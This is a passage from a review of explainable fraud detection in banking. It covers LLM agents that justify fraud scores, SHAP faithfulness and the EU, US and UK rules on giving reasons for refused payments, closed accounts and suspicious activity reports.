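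One of the payments was a withdrawal of 411,567 through an account that had received money from nine senders. The fraud model gave it a score of 0.677. In its rationale, the agent called this score "the strongest piece of evidence" and mentioned the nine senders, but wrongly concluded that the payment was genuine because the nearest genuine example was closer (0.014) than the nearest fraud (0.072). PaySim has about 775 genuine payments for every fraud, so unless the two reference pools were the same size, the nearest genuine example would often be closer just because there are more genuine examples.

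In all eight disagreements, the agent reported the distances correctly but gave them too much weight, so an analyst who checked each fact in the rationale would have found nothing wrong.

The agent never chose to escalate a payment, so the researcher devised a rule that sends a payment to a person when the agent contradicts a fairly confident score from the fraud model. The rule caught two payments, and the agent was wrong on both, but the researcher had designed it on the same 60 cases. On the other 58, the agent was right 39 times and the fraud model 41 times, so a bank would still have done better to ignore the agent's verdicts. The researcher suggests using such an agent to gather and document evidence rather than to replace the fraud model. A stronger language model might do better, since the one used here, Llama 3.3 70B, was the weakest of the five that He and Martens tested.

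### FRACTION: writing the case for a given verdict

*FRACTION* (Soh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the National University of Singapore and ByteDance that writes justifications from a graph of records. The agent receives a record, a label marking it as risky or not, and the first 220 characters of each neighbouring record. It has up to ten rounds to choose which neighbours to read in full or in part. It then writes a report with five sections: a summary, the record's text, its other features, its neighbours, and an overall assessment.

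In the fraud ring, an agent like this could start from account A, read the records of accounts B and C, and report their chargebacks, which an analyst would find useful. But FRACTION has no access to a fraud model's score or calculations, so its report couldn't show whether the model had used those chargebacks.

The three datasets contain reviews and company records, not payments. One has 67,395 Yelp reviews, and another has 37,126 Amazon reviews, each labeled "risky" if fewer than half of its votes were "helpful". The third has 2.1 million daily snapshots of companies from an advertising platform, which is closer to financial fraud but still concerns advertisers.

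To train FRACTION, Soh and colleagues used a large language model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, to produce example investigations, and trained a smaller one, Qwen3.6-27B, on those that scored at least 4 out of 5. GPT-5.5 graded the reports, giving 35% of the weight to whether the records supported the claims, 25% each to correct use of the graph and to helpfulness, 10% to agreement with the label, and 5% to brevity. The paper calls the first criterion "faithfulness", but this means faithfulness to the records, not to a fraud model.

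The researchers compared FRACTION with seven published methods and with language models that saw only the target record. The table gives average grades on 400 test records per dataset, with the share of reports graded 3 or higher in brackets.

| Data | Best other method | FRACTION |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 2.69 (37%) | 3.71 (92%) |
| Amazon reviews | 2.56 (24%) | 4.17 (99%) |
| Advertisers | 3.03 (46%) | 4.10 (94%) |

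FRACTION learned from reports that had already scored well under the same grading scheme, which gave it an advantage. This probably explains only a small part of its lead, because removing the quality filter from training lowered the grades only a little. Replacing the agent's search with a fixed set of neighbours lowered them most. Choosing which records to read therefore seems to be the most valuable part of the method.

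There is little evidence that the grades match human judgment. On 20 reports per dataset, GPT-5.5's grades correlated with people's at 0.72 on Yelp and 0.46 on Amazon. Soh and colleagues report no such comparison for advertisers.

The grading also assumes the label is correct, which is a more serious problem for fraud work. If a bank gave the agent a false alert labelled "fraud", a report clearing the customer would lose marks because it contradicted the label.

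### Drafting suspicious activity reports

The authorities who read suspicious activity reports want to know what a customer did, not how a fraud model works. A draft report therefore has to match the records, whether or not it is faithful to the model. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the US authorities that the final stages of preparing a report take 25 to 315 minutes.

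Naik and colleagues first gave case data directly to general language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were reasonable for simple cases. In complicated cases, the models made up transactions and conversations even when instructed not to add anything, and correcting the drafts used up the time saved.

In their own system, tree-based models suggest the type of crime, and specialised agents look for particular signs, such as unusual locations or payment volumes. One agent writes the draft, and another checks its amounts, dates and names against the source data. A privacy filter hides personal details from outside language models and restores them in the draft, which an investigator then edits.

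Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Component | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Unusual locations | 5.00 |
| Account integrity | 4.67 |
| Disputes and chargebacks | 4.50 |
| Payment volume and speed | 4.00 |
| Messages and other text | 4.00 |
| Country risk | 3.80 |
| Completeness of the draft | 3.52 |
| Analysis of transactions | 3.50 |
| Efficiency gains | 3.06 |

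Naik and colleagues report time savings of about 61%, but they calculated this by dividing the efficiency rating of 3.06 by 5, not by measuring time. By the same calculation, the lowest possible rating would count as a saving of 20%. They don't report how many drafts the investigators rated or how many false statements the drafts contained. Still, the investigators rated nearly all the evidence-gathering components above the draft.

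### Checking claims about the customer

The usual safeguard is to link each claim to a record. This catches invented transactions, but not missing facts or poor judgment, as the 411,567 withdrawal shows.

*Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* proposes a stricter rule for suspicious activity reports. A claim about a transaction or a link between two parties needs a SHAP value above a set threshold. This ties the report to the fraud model, but a high SHAP value doesn't prove that the sentence describes the fact correctly. The rule could also exclude important evidence that the fraud model never received, such as a victim's phone call to the bank.

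In a counterfactual check, an evaluator changes one input and sees whether the text changes as it should. Van den Bulck and colleagues relabelled girls as boys and left everything else the same, and gpt-4.1's explanations became less positive (0.36 instead of 0.44, on a scale from −1 to 1). The tone should have stayed the same because the predictions and SHAP values hadn't changed. A bank could test a system like FRACTION by giving it the same payment twice with opposite verdicts. If both reports were equally convincing, the bank couldn't treat either one as evidence for its verdict.

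If a report includes the claim that the bank would have approved the payment without the new device, the bank can test the claim by rescoring the payment with that detail changed, as with any counterfactual explanation.

Human review is the last safeguard, and it is weakest against the errors that Van den Bulck and colleagues found most often. When a language model reverses a surprising SHAP value, the resulting text fits common sense, so a reviewer who cannot see the original values has no reason to doubt it.

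### Readability and misplaced confidence

The best argument for these reports is that people find them easier to use. OCBC first showed its analysts charts of SHAP values, which they found slow to interpret. The analysts said the written reports made alerts easier to sort and drew their attention to non-financial warning signs they didn't usually monitor. In a clinical study, *NEURON* (2026), written explanations scored 0.807 on measures of how well they suited human readers, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP values alone.

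An explanation can be easy to read and still be wrong. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* cites a survey in which more than 90% of non-experts found SHAP-based narratives convincing. A plausible false statement may convince them equally well. In the experiments with the merchant's analysts, even lists of features raised the analysts' confidence without improving their decisions, and fluent prose could make this problem worse.

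A bank can avoid a language model's translation errors by using templates instead. Someone could write a plain description of each of the 280 features once, and an ordinary program could then fill in the correct numbers and directions every time. The bank could reserve the language model for work that a template can't do, such as finding relevant records among hundreds of neighbours and linking to them, and leave the verdict to the analyst. Nobody has yet tested whether analysts decide better with a language model's prose than with a list of templated descriptions. OCBC's analysts compared the prose only with charts.

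## What laws and supervisors require

As of December 2026, neither EU nor US law has a general rule that bars banks from using fraud models whose decisions they can't explain, although technical papers often claim that banks may not use them. Uddin and Aziz, for example, call such a model "not deployable" from a compliance standpoint. In practice, 46% of UK financial firms in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely.

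Banks must show supervisors that they control their models, give customers reasons for some decisions, and report suspected crime to the authorities with the facts behind the suspicion. An explanation that fulfils one of these duties may be useless for another, and giving it to the wrong person may be illegal.

### Showing a supervisor that a model is under control

In the US, the claim usually rests on April 2011 guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7 and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued as Bulletin 2011-12. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew Bulletin 2011-12, along with a 2021 statement on models that help detect money laundering.

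The 2011 guidance called for documentation detailed enough for an outsider to understand how a model worked. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, states only that adequate documentation "helps to support effective model risk management". It mentions explanation methods once, as a way to check that a model's design is sound. A bank can examine the theory behind the model, but for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could therefore choose benchmarking over an explanation method such as SHAP.

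The guidance is also not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance's scope does not match the risks of a modern fraud system very well. It covers boosted-tree models but not handwritten blocking rules, because the agencies exclude deterministic rules with no statistical theory behind them. Rules that software has learned from data are probably covered, since a statistical method produced them. Generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance, so if a language-model agent overrules a boosted-tree model, only the boosted-tree model is covered. The agencies still expect banks to govern such agents themselves, and the OCC says the agencies plan to ask the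 public for information about banks' use of AI.

For models within its scope, the guidance describes three kinds of check. The bank reviews the design, compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes, and keeps monitoring the model in use. For fraud, that comparison has to wait for labels, which can take days to arrive or never come, and a bank under attack may not have that time. The agencies accept that an urgent need can justify using a model before validation is complete, if the bank gives closer attention to the model's limitations and adds controls. It could, for instance, cap the number of payments that a new model may block.

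Explanations may be most useful to a supervisor when the bank has bought its model from a vendor. The Federal Reserve notes that a vendor may keep the code, data and method secret, yet expects the bank to understand the model's design and performance. KernelSHAP can help because it works without access to the model's code.

A SHAP list for one payment would not satisfy a supervisor because it explains only that payment. SHAP values averaged over many payments could support the design review if the bank had also tested whether they were faithful to the model. They could not replace the comparison with real outcomes, because a model can miss most fraud even when its SHAP values are accurate.

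In September 2025, the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, published *Managing explanations*. In it, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues warn that explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable. They suggest that supervisors could accept a model that is harder to explain if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards. This suggestion is close to the opposite of the claim in the technical papers.

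EU requirements for some fraud models are more specific. Under the current technical standards, a bank may skip strong authentication (such as a password plus a code sent to a phone) for payments that its risk analysis rates as safe. If it does, auditors must review its method, model and reported fraud rates every year. The review covers the model's results as well as its design, so an explanation alone would not be enough here either.

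### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. Point 5(b) of the annex covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but makes an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. The exception matters more for systems used in lending, such as one that looks for false identities in loan applications, because a model that only scores payments for fraud doesn't assess creditworthiness.

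Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the exception does not extend to life and health insurance, according to the law firm William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*. A system that prices health insurance remains high-risk even if it can also detect fraud, unless the fraud detection is a separate system with its own purpose. The guidelines classify systems by intended purpose, so a bank that also used its fraud score to set credit limits could presumably lose the exception.

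The classification also determines who has a right to an explanation under the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that affect them significantly, but only if the decision relied on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. If an ordinary fraud model refuses a customer's payment, the customer has no such right.

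The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the same new date for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so lawyers could argue over whether it already applies to credit scoring, but the answer does not affect payment fraud.

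Even where Article 86 applies, it matters only when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives no right to an explanation, according to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. For a refused payment, the law to check is the GDPR.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. Both can apply whether or not the computer used AI. This is useful because it is still hard to tell an AI system from a simple algorithm, according to a manual on the website of Austria's social ministry. A rule written by a person that automatically blocks a payment can be subject to the same duties as a neural network.

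Whether a blocked payment is significant enough depends on its consequences. A refused order for $60 headphones probably isn't, because the customer can use another card. A blocked deposit on a house or the closure of someone's only bank account might be.

A bank can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the final decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, December 2023), a German credit agency produced scores and lenders decided whether to lend. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud-detection company could be responsible for an automated decision if a merchant refuses nearly every payment that the company scores as risky. If an analyst approves or refuses payments based on the score without really considering each case, the analyst's review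 would be weak evidence of human involvement.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions that a contract requires, that the customer has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The preamble lists fraud monitoring among the purposes for which a law may authorise them. Banks can therefore block payments automatically in many cases, but the customer may still have a right to know how the decision was made.

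The Court explained what this right includes in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough.

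The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation. A SHAP list is a feature attribution and, as the earlier Shapley value example showed, doesn't show a customer which change would have reversed the decision. A statement such as "We would have approved this payment if it had come from a connection in your card's country" is much closer to what the Court described.

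The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal matter. An explanation that sounds reasonable but describes a different calculation would not meet the Court's standard. The bank can use a SHAP list as part of the evidence when it writes its answer, but the list alone would probably not be intelligible enough.

### The new EU payment rules

Payment law separately requires banks to give reasons, even when a person made the decision. Under PSD2, the EU directive now in force, a bank that refuses a payment order must notify the customer and, if possible, give the reasons, unless another law forbids it. A new Payment Services Regulation will be more demanding, but it is not yet law. The payments practitioner Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. The European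 Parliament still has to hold its second reading. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so banks will not have to comply with them until late 2028 at the earliest.

The Council of the EU's final compromise text of April 2026 requires banks to monitor transactions and suspend a payment when they have "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud. They must make all reasonable efforts to contact the customer and provide enough information for the customer to understand the risks. If they then decide not to carry out the payment, they must give the customer "the specific reasons" and, where applicable, explain how to correct the decision. The text no longer qualifies the requirement to give reasons with "if possible".

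The process has two stages because some member states wanted the rules to fit better with the GDPR, according to an earlier note from the presidency of the Council of the EU. The presidency therefore proposed that monitoring should only suspend a payment, with a further assessment before the final decision. For instant transfers, however, the bank no longer has to contact the customer, and it has to decide and send the reasons within ten seconds of receiving the order. No analyst can review a case that fast, so these decisions will in practice be automatic.

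The ten-second limit also rules out some explanation methods. GNNExplainer takes about seven seconds per explanation, which would leave only three for everything else, and SHAP methods that treat the model as a black box can be even slower. TreeSHAP would usually be fast enough, and so would masks that a model computes along with its score.

A reason that is available quickly may still not justify refusing a payment. Under the Council of the EU text, an unusual payment order is not "by itself" a sufficient reason to suspect fraud. If the main reason on a SHAP list is "unusually large for this customer", the bank would need further evidence, such as a report that the payee's account had received stolen money, even if the list is completely accurate. An isolation forest detects only unusual payments, so its output could not justify a refusal without other evidence.

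The text sets no minimum probability of fraud for a suspicion to be justified. About 15% of the payments in the merchant's review band were fraudulent. A bank could argue that a 15% chance of fraud is a good reason to suspend a payment and call the customer, but it seems a weak reason to refuse the payment after the customer has confirmed it. A SHAP list can't settle the question because it shows which features raised the score, not how often payments with that score are fraudulent.

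Banks will also need evidence about payments they let through. If a bank had good reason to suspect fraud but did not suspend the payment, the customer will not bear the loss, unless the customer acted fraudulently. The burden of proof is on the bank, so if a customer who lost €5,000 claimed that the warning signs were obvious, the bank would have to show that they were not. The stored SHAP list might help either side. If it shows that a new device and a suspicious payee had both pushed the score up to just below the bank's threshold, the customer could use it as evidence that the bank had noticed the danger.

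The bank that receives the money has different duties. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, an account of the political agreement of November 2025, it must freeze any transaction it finds suspicious. Under the narrower April text, it may return the money if it has good reason to suspect fraud, and must do so only if the reasons are "clear and incontrovertible".

These rules apply to banks and other payment providers. The online merchant described earlier is refusing its own sales, so the rules would not require it to give customers specific reasons. Those customers would have to rely on the GDPR or consumer law.

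### Reasons owed in the US and the UK

The US has no equivalent general duty to explain a refused payment. Papers on explainable AI often cite Regulation B, which requires lenders to give applicants the specific, principal reasons for "adverse action" on credit. Its definition of adverse action excludes refusing a transaction at the point of sale, so the regulation doesn't require a card issuer to explain why it declined a suspicious purchase, unless the refusal amounts to closing the account, making its terms worse, or denying a request for more credit. Ordinary debit card payments and bank transfers usually involve no credit, so the regulation doesn't cover them either.

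If the issuer then closes a credit card account because it suspects fraud, Regulation B generally applies. Within 30 days, the issuer has to send the reasons or tell the customer how to request them. When the reasons come from a scoring system, they have to be factors that the system actually scored. A faithful SHAP calculation could help identify them, although the main reason can change when a bank retrains its model. If an investigator closed the account after reading its history, the reasons are the investigator's, and a SHAP list would explain only the fraud score.

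The UK has strengthened the duty to explain account closures. A provider that ends an open-ended payment account contract made on or after 28 April 2026 must normally give 90 days' notice and an explanation specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. Exceptions include suspected serious crime. As under the EU payment rules, the customer is entitled to know why the provider acted, and the reason may have little to do with how a model calculated a score.

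### Documenting a suspicion

When a bank suspects money laundering or certain other crimes, it has to report this to the authorities. A US bank generally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report. The report should set out who did what, when and where, and why it looks criminal. It should therefore describe the account's activity ("The account normally received €300 a week and received €9,000 from eleven strangers on Monday") rather than the model's calculation ("The ratio of seven-day to 180-day inflows added 0.34 to the log-odds").

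A SHAP list therefore can't serve as the report, but it can show an investigator where to look. If the list points to inflows, the investigator can open the account history and describe the payments. The report is then based on those payments, so it would be just as valid if the SHAP values were wrong. Of the duties, this one depends least on an explanation being faithful to the model.

In October 2025, FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that collects suspicious activity reports, confirmed that banks don't have to record why they decided not to file one. A US bank whose model closes alerts automatically would therefore not break the reporting rules just because it recorded no explanation. Recording the model's reasons would still be wise, because a supervisor may ask whether the model is missing crimes.

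From July 2027, new EU rules will deal directly with automated decisions about money laundering. Banks may use AI, but a person must be meaningfully involved in any decision to refuse or end a customer relationship. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report to the authorities. A bank may therefore have to explain a decision and keep a report secret in the same letter.

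### A blocked transfer and a closed account

Suppose a customer of an EU bank orders a €4,000 transfer to someone they have never paid before. The fraud model gives the transfer a score of 0.91, mainly because of the new payee, a new device, and a warning from another bank about the payee's account. The bank phones the customer, who says the money is for a used car but can't name the seller. The bank refuses the transfer because it thinks the customer is being scammed.

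The next day, an investigator finds that three strangers had paid a total of €4,200 into the account an hour before the transfer. The customer now looks like a money mule. The investigator reports the suspicion to the authorities, and the bank decides to close the account.

| Who | After the refused transfer | After the report and the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | That the bank refused the transfer and, if possible, why | That the account is closing and when, but nothing that reveals the report |
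| Supervisor | The score, the explanation, the call record and the model's test results | The same, plus the report and the reasons for closing the account |
| Bank's investigator | The score, the explanation and the customer's records | The same, plus the report |

As long as the bank regards the customer as a victim, it has good reason to explain why it stopped a payment. It could write, "We stopped this transfer because you have not paid this person before, the order came from a new device, and we have concerns about the receiving account." This could keep the customer from trying again through another bank. The bank should be careful with details about the payee, who also has a right to privacy and may be innocent.

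The law limits what a bank can say about a report of suspicious activity. EU law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, is about to report them, or is analysing their account for money laundering. Under US law, a bank may not disclose a suspicious activity report or anything that would reveal that one exists, but the ban doesn't cover the underlying facts. In the UK, tipping off a suspect can be a crime.

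The closure letter will therefore be much shorter than the letter about the transfer. PSD2 lets a bank end an open-ended account contract with two months' notice if the contract allows it, and doesn't require the bank to give reasons. Stricter rules apply to basic accounts, and national law may add others. The bank can say that it is using the contract's termination clause. It shouldn't invent a reason, such as low use of the account, because the customer could dispute it and the supervisor could object.

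The customer might then ask for their data under the GDPR, including the SHAP list. If the decision to refuse the transfer was automated and significant enough, the bank may have to explain the main factors behind it. But a list that included "three incoming payments from strangers", with a date after the refusal, would reveal that the bank had analysed the account afterwards. EU anti-money-laundering law allows member states to restrict access to data in such cases. The bank has to store the explanation of the refusal separately from that of the later analysis, or its staff may send both.

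Under the April text from the Council of the EU, banks will have to share information about suspected fraudsters, including their reasons for the suspicion. They may not share how a customer typically behaves when using their login details, so a bank would have to remove a feature such as typing speed from a SHAP list before passing it on. The receiving bank may not end a customer relationship on the basis of shared information alone without assessing it. In the example, the other bank's warning concerned the payee, and the investigator had found other evidence against the customer, so the closure would probably comply. It would not comply if the system had closed the account automatically because another bank's warning raised the score above a threshold.

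### How much a bank can keep secret

Bans on tipping off protect investigations by keeping reports of suspicious activity, and the analysis behind them, confidential. They don't give banks a general right to withhold explanations. When a bank refuses a card payment because it suspects fraud, the cardholder is usually either the genuine buyer or a thief's victim, so explaining the refusal usually doesn't warn a suspect.

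Withholding reasons can also reveal a report. If a bank always gives specific reasons except when it has reported the customer, a customer who gets a letter without reasons can infer that the bank reported them. The new payment rules could make this worse, because specific reasons will become normal. A bank could reduce the risk by using the same short wording for many closures that don't involve a report, but then innocent customers would learn less.

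In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court ruled that a company can't withhold an explanation just by declaring its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Customers also rarely need the secret parts. A company can explain that a new device and a foreign connection led to a refusal without revealing the model's 400 columns, its trees or its thresholds.

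The risk of teaching fraudsters is more serious, but the new EU rules surprisingly give banks less room to avoid it. PSD2 allows a bank that blocks a card to withhold its reasons if giving them would "compromise objectively justified security reasons". The April text removes this exception for blocked cards and other payment instruments, so a bank can withhold its reasons only if the law bans disclosure. The text keeps the security exception for when a bank denies another company access to a customer's account, so the omission seems deliberate.

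A bank must therefore give reasons that are specific enough for the customer but not very useful to a thief. Suppose a thief could change ten things about a refused payment, and only one of them caused the refusal. Knowing the reason, the thief could fix it in one attempt instead of perhaps ten, which might themselves raise the alarm. But "the amount was unusually high for a new device" still leaves the thief to guess the limit, whereas "we would have approved $480" gives an amount that would have been accepted.

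Who receives the reason matters as much as its wording. The shop can show a plain refusal at checkout while the bank sends the reason to the cardholder's app, where a thief who has only the card number won't see it. If the thief has taken over the account and can read the messages, the bank should use another channel, such as a call to a phone number that has been on file for years. Sending the reason privately to the cardholder doesn't help when the cardholder is the one committing fraud.

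A full SHAP list is a poor choice because it doesn't show the customer how to get the payment through, and a patient thief could collect lists from many refused payments to work out how the model behaves. A counterfactual is more useful to the customer, but also to a thief. For most refused payments, the safest useful answer is probably two or three reasons in plain words, without weights or limits, and a way for the real cardholder to prove who they are.
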